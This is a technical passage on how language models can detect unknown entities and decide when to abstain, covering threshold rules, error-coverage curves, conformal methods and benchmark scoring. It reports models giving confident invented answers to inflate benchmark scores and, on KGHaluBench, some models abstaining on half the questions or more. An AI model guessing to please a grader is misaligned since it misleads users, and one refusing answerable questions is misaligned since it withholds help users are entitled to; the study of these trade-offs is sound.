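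There is more evidence on whether the internal signal transfers between languages than on whether refusals do. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) used probes to separate questions with true premises from those with false premises. The difference between languages was roughly linear, so shifting the average hidden state of one language toward that of another let a probe work in both. Fine-tuning only on translations of questions also improved the signal in other languages. Whether a model that learns to decline to answer in English will also decline in Polish depends on whether its refusals use this shared signal.

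Training for other kinds of refusal can also interfere. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) taught models to decline both harmful requests and questions they could not answer. Teaching safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and correct answers, but both were preserved when knowledge refusals came first, and the models still refused both kinds of request.

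### Learning to reject odd names instead of unknown ones

The methods described so far train on real questions that a model fails or on unanswerable problems. Invented entities are an attractive addition, because every model should say it does not know them and Jung and Gonen's program can generate new names in any field. But a model trained on them could learn to rely on spelling. If the known countries are France and Japan and the unknown one is Eprurg, the model can reduce its training error by saying it does not know any name with unusual spelling. It would then do well on new names from the same generator without having learned to base its answers on whether a name is familiar.

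Real names can create a similar shortcut. If most of the obscure people in a training set come from a few countries, a model could learn to decline questions about anyone whose name sounds like it comes from one of those countries. Comparing how often the model wrongly abstains for names of different origins would reveal this.

To detect reliance on spelling, a test needs known entities with unusual names and unknown ones with ordinary names:

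| Name | Reply if the model relies on familiarity | Reply if it relies on spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan (known, ordinary name) | Answers | Answers |
| Saoirse Ronan (known, unusual name) | Answers | Declines |
| Wilson Brown (unknown, ordinary name) | Declines | Answers |
| Eprurg (unknown, unusual name) | Declines | Declines |

Only Ronan and Brown distinguish the two explanations.

Two recent studies offer ways to build better pairs. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the real entity in a question with a fictional one of the same type and keeps every other word. This rules out differences in the question's wording, but the fictional names may still look different from real ones. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates names by choosing each letter according to how often it follows the previous one in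 real names of the same kind, then removes any that match existing entities. These names have much the same letter patterns as real ones, although longer sequences of letters can still look odd.

A further check is whether the letter-based classifier described earlier can predict which unknown names the trained model will say it does not know. If it can, spelling probably influences the refusals. The names in this test must not appear in the training set, because the model could also have memorized that "Eprurg" goes with "I don't know".

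Testing a model on real names it has never seen avoids the artificial spelling of invented ones. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a model trained only on synthetic text built around a chosen set of seed entities, so the researchers could search all of its training text. They compared 500 of the seeds with 600 other real entities whose Wikipedia pages were about equally popular. The model abstained on 20% of the seeds and 67% of the others. OLMoE, a model trained on web text, abstained on only 7% of those others, so the names themselves don't make models in general abstain.

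Some of the 600 entities appeared in the synthetic text even though they were not seeds. The model abstained on 59% of these, which implies a rate of about 75% for the 302 whose names never appeared. Abstention rose as exposure to the name fell, as expected if the model relies on familiarity. Few developers can repeat this test exactly, because they seldom have this much control over the training text, but they can run a similar one with entities that appeared after a model's training data ended.

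## Setting the threshold and scoring abstention

A detector of unknown entities produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the system answers. The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a needless refusal, and on how often users ask about unknown entities. Benchmark designers make a similar choice when they decide how many points to deduct for a wrong answer. Most deduct none, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

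### Chow's rule

The standard rule for this decision goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains it, a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. An answer that has a probability $p$ of being correct is then worth giving if

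$$p-(1-p)L>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If $t$ stands for this minimum probability, solving $t=L/(1+L)$ for the penalty gives

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 therefore correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. For example, if four answers each have a 0.75 probability of being correct, on average three will be right and one wrong. With a penalty of 3, they earn 3 − 3 = 0 points, the same as abstaining four times.

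Chow assumed that the system knows all the classes and their probabilities in advance, as Dalitz, in *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, points out. With unknown entities, the probability of a correct answer has to include the chance that the model knows nothing about the entity:

$$p=P(\text{known})\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{known})+P(\text{unknown})\,P(\text{lucky guess}).$$

Suppose a probe estimates an 80% chance that the model knows an entity, and the model answers 90% of such questions correctly when it knows the entity and almost none when it doesn't. Then $p$ is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so a system with a threshold of 0.75 should decline to answer, even though both probabilities are above 0.75.

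The rule also depends on probabilities that match how often answers are correct. About 80% of the answers with a probability of about 0.8 should be correct, which a developer can check by grading a sample. Token probabilities often fail this check, as in the example where "Warsaw" gets a probability of 0.45 as the birthplace of the invented Roman Lewandowicz.

### When a good AUROC is not enough

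Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, 50 of them about entities the model doesn't know. A detector that correctly flags 95% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 will flag about 143 questions on average (47.5 + 95). Two thirds of the flagged questions will be about entities the model knows.

This detector is good by the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.98 if the scores of known and unknown entities follow bell curves of equal width. AUROC does not depend on how common unknown entities are, but the share of flags that are false alarms does. That share would be about 10% if half the questions were about unknown entities, and about 91% if only 1% of them were.

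Whether the detector is worth using depends on the penalty for an invented answer. This calculation assumes that the model answers every question about a known entity correctly and invents an answer to every question about an unknown one. Declining all flagged questions prevents 47.5 invented answers but loses 95 correct ones, so it raises the score only if the penalty exceeds 2 points per invented answer. The table compares this threshold with a stricter one on the same detector, which flags only 2% of known entities and, assuming the same bell curves, 81% of unknown ones.

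| Setting | Correct answers lost | Inventions left | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 50 | 900 | 0 |
| Flags 2% of known entities | 19 | 9.6 | 921 | 749 |
| Flags 10% of known entities | 95 | 2.5 | 853 | 808 |

With a penalty of 1, flagging 10% of known entities is worse than having no detector, while flagging 2% is better. With a penalty of 19, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.95, flagging 10% is best. The AUROC is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to choose a threshold.

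### Error against share answered

A curve of error rate against coverage is more informative because it shows the error rate at every threshold. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, a developer grades the model's answers, ranks them by score, and calculates both quantities as the threshold falls.

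For example, suppose the fifth, eighth and ninth of ten ranked answers are wrong. Giving only the top four results in 40% coverage and no errors. At 70% coverage, one of seven answers is wrong, an error rate of 14%, and at full coverage the error rate is 30%. With no penalty for errors, giving all ten answers scores highest, with 7 points. With a penalty of 1, giving seven is best, with 6 − 1 = 5 points. With a penalty of 3, giving four is best, with 4 points.

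Chow showed that an optimal system's error rate can be calculated from how its rejection rate changes with the threshold. If the probabilities are exact, the inputs that the system starts to reject when the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.76 have about a 25% chance of error. Adding up the expected errors from each such step gives the error rate at every threshold without grading any answers. In practice the probabilities are estimates, so developers still need graded answers.

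A single number can mislead if it leaves out either coverage or error. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore does not count low coverage as a failure without also reporting the error rate. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. But Llama abstained on 31% of the questions and hallucinated on 30%, while Gemma abstained on fewer than 3% and hallucinated on 59%. Of the answers they gave, 44% of Llama's and 60% of Gemma's were wrong. Abstaining often can also make a model much less useful. GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each abstained on about half the questions or more.

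### Choosing a threshold without labeled unknowns

Developers can easily collect questions about entities a model knows, and a log of users' questions will contain some about unknown entities, but nobody has marked which ones. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, showed how to set a threshold from two such sets. They studied classifiers, but the method needs only a score, so it could also work with names:

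1. Collect a clean set that contains only known entities and an unlabeled mixed set from real use.
2. Choose an upper limit $\alpha$ on the share of unknown entities in the mixed set.
3. For each possible threshold, measure the share of each set that the detector flags, and estimate the share of unknown entities it catches:

$$\text{caught}=\frac{\text{flagged in mixed set}-(1-\alpha)\times\text{flagged in clean set}}{\alpha}.$$

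4. Use the threshold that flags the fewest questions while still catching the desired share, such as 95%.

The detector in the earlier example flags 10% of clean questions and 14.25% of mixed ones. If 95% of the mixed questions are about known entities, they account for 9.5 of the 14.25 percentage points. The other 4.75 points must come from questions about unknown entities, which make up 5% of the set, so the detector catches 4.75/5 = 95% of them.

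With small samples, chance differences between the two sets can distort this estimate. Liu and colleagues proved that if each set contains more than

$$n=\frac12\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

items, the true share caught falls short of the target by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The requirement is demanding when unknown entities are rare. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.05, it is about 1.3 million questions per set if 5% of the mixed set is unknown, and about 7,900 if half is. The formula is conservative, and in their experiments smaller sets were often enough. On the four largest real datasets, with roughly 5,000 to 10,000 items per set, the method caught close to the intended 95%.

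The guarantee covers missed unknowns but not false alarms. On six standard datasets, the method flagged between 0.06% and 85% of known items, depending mostly on how well the score separated the two groups. Setting $\alpha$ too high is safe for detection but can cause many more false alarms. Raising it by at most one percentage point above the true value increased false alarms by up to 25 points. No one can derive a guaranteed upper limit on the true value from the data alone, because some unknown items may score exactly like known ones. Someone has to estimate it, for example by inspecting a sample of real questions.

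*Conformal abstention* is an alternative for developers who can grade answers. It needs no labels for unknown entities, only a set of $n$ questions like those users will ask, with each of the model's answers marked right or wrong. The developer then chooses the loosest threshold at which the number of wrong answers $k$ satisfies

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le r,$$

where $r$ is the highest acceptable error rate. The added 1 treats the next question as if the system were going to get it wrong. With 999 graded questions and a limit of 5%, the system may give at most 49 wrong answers. The chance of a wrong answer to the next question is then at most 5%, averaged over the possible sets of graded questions.

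The 5% limit on wrong answers is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only 10% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong without breaking the limit. The limit also covers all kinds of questions together, so when 4.9% of questions are about unknown entities, a system can invent answers to all of them and stay within the limit if it makes no other mistakes. A developer who cares about unknown entities in particular therefore needs a separate limit for them.

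Both methods can fail when users' questions change, but they depend on different assumptions. Conformal abstention assumes that new questions come from the same mixture as the graded ones. If the share about unknown entities rises from 5% to 20%, the error rate can rise well above its limit. Liu and colleagues' threshold still works in that case, as long as the unknown entities are of the same kind. It can fail if users start asking about a new kind, or if an attacker chooses names that look familiar. Liu and colleagues note that a guarantee of this type makes no sense against an adversary.

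The method also gives a wrong estimate if the clean questions differ from ordinary questions about known entities. Suppose the clean questions are well written but users make typing errors, which lead the detector to flag 12% of their questions about known entities instead of 10%. Those questions then account for 11.4 of the 14.25 points, leaving 2.85 for questions about unknown entities. The detector therefore catches 57% of questions about unknown entities, but the formula still gives 95%.

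### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

When asked three times for OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai's birthday, "if you know", DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates instead of abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace such answers to pre-training and to how developers evaluate models afterwards.

The argument about pre-training concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose a text contains ten statements of birthdays: four of Einstein's, four of Marie Curie's, and one each for two other people. The share of statements about people who appear only once, here 20%, is a standard estimate of how likely the next statement is to be about somebody new. A model that imitates such text will also state birthdays for people it has not learned about, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. In the theorem, the error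 rate is at least about

$$s-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where $s$ is the share of facts that appear exactly once, $|E|$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the text. With $s$ at 20% and $\delta$ at zero, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. The familiar summary, that a model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of them appear once, therefore holds only approximately and for very large datasets.

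The theorem applies to models that closely imitate their training text, so it does not make invented answers inevitable. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem also does not explain all invented answers, since models often make up references even though publications usually appear in many places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may be because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

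*Innovation* (2026) points to a limitation of the earlier theory this work builds on. That theory defines truth only by the training source, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer theorem starts by dividing statements into valid and wrong ones, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors.

Later training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing can only raise the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gives little. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found the same problem in four widely used benchmarks. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate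 than GPT-5-mini, even though it answers more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors.

The incentive to guess varies with the question. A guess at an unknown person's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, while a guess at their nationality may often be right. If the entity does not exist, no guess can be correct, so abstaining loses no points. Right-or-wrong grading therefore rewards guessing mainly about real entities, but models that learn to guess about those may also guess about invented ones.

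### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer and how sure it should be before answering. For example, a wrong answer might lose 3 points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. They call this an *open rubric*. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula and the later version give 3.) They would add such instructions to the main benchmarks because developers pay less attention to separate hallucination tests.

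Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree. The table shows the average score per question before and after adding the safeguard.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
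| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's score under ordinary grading, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank has a reason not to use it. It raises every score when the penalty is 1. Stating the rule also helps by itself, so the models can adjust to it to some extent. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

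The proposal has limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Users seldom state a penalty, so a model could learn to abstain under exam instructions and still guess in ordinary conversation. Sorting replies into three categories also ignores hedged answers and treats a small mistake like a dangerous one. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* adds that new scoring rules affect training only where a benchmark also serves as training data. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors changes training directly and, as described earlier, can greatly reduce wrong answers.

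### Scores on a benchmark that penalizes errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs one of the few prominent benchmarks with a penalty for wrong answers. The benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software, written with the help of a language model. One, quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. The instructions tell the model being tested that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

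The benchmark reports three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions to which it gives a wrong answer, instead of declining or being partly right. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so it corresponds to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. The three are linked:

$$\text{net score}=\text{accuracy}-\text{hallucination rate}\times(100\%-\text{accuracy}).$$

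In November 2025, the best score was 4.8 and only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, even though the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, but Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The table compares Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1, using the published figures and the formula above. All numbers except the hallucination rate and the scores are percentages of all questions, and they are rounded.

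| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but on most of the questions it doesn't get right, it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. It would score higher than Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. Fable 5.1 may still be the better choice for a user who can easily check each answer.

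A low hallucination rate does not guarantee a high net score either. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but was not among the top three on net score. The formula implies that it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

These results provide little evidence about how models handle invented names, which PhantomBench tests. Paul Redding is a real philosopher, and a model may know a lot about him without knowing the year in question. AA-Omniscience mostly tests whether models recognize gaps of this kind.

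### What to do after a flag

Declining to answer is the simplest response to a flagged name, but it withholds many correct answers if two thirds of the flags are false alarms. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines should also tell users where to find reliable information.

Asking which entity the user means helps when a name or abbreviation is ambiguous. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots without web search what "PGGB" stands for, and each invented an expansion. A human assistant might have asked where the user saw the abbreviation. But for a name like Wilson Brown, more context cannot supply facts the model never learned, and asking "Which Wilson Brown?" could also suggest that the model knows several.

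Suggesting a spelling is useful when the name in the question is very close to a known one, as with "Michael Joordan". The model should ask whether the user meant the known name before it answers, because an obscure person's name may differ from a famous one by a single letter. PhantomBench counts all these replies as abstention, so its results do not show which one serves users best.

Searching can recover correct answers that a refusal would lose. Chow's reasoning extends to this choice if each action gets an expected value. Suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points and a search costs 0.1 points in time and money. If it leads to a correct answer 70% of the time, a wrong one 5% of the time and no answer otherwise, its expected value is

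$$0.70-3\times0.05-0.1=0.45,$$

compared with 0 for declining. False alarms then mostly cause a delay instead of a lost answer, so a system that can search can afford to flag more names.

A model that can search still needs a good familiarity score. Without one, it may search for facts it could recall or answer from memory when it should search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model also needs some knowledge to search well, for instance to understand an acronym in the question. A model that has little knowledge but can detect its gaps can be a good choice for a system with search. In Jackson and colleagues' 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of just 26%.

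Some facts, such as an unlisted birthday, are not online at all, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that some questions have no answer however well a model searches. A search may also return only unreliable pages, such as one about a different person with the same name or one containing false claims planted about an invented person. If the only result is a doubtful page, the system should give the answer it finds there only if the probability that the answer is correct is above the threshold.
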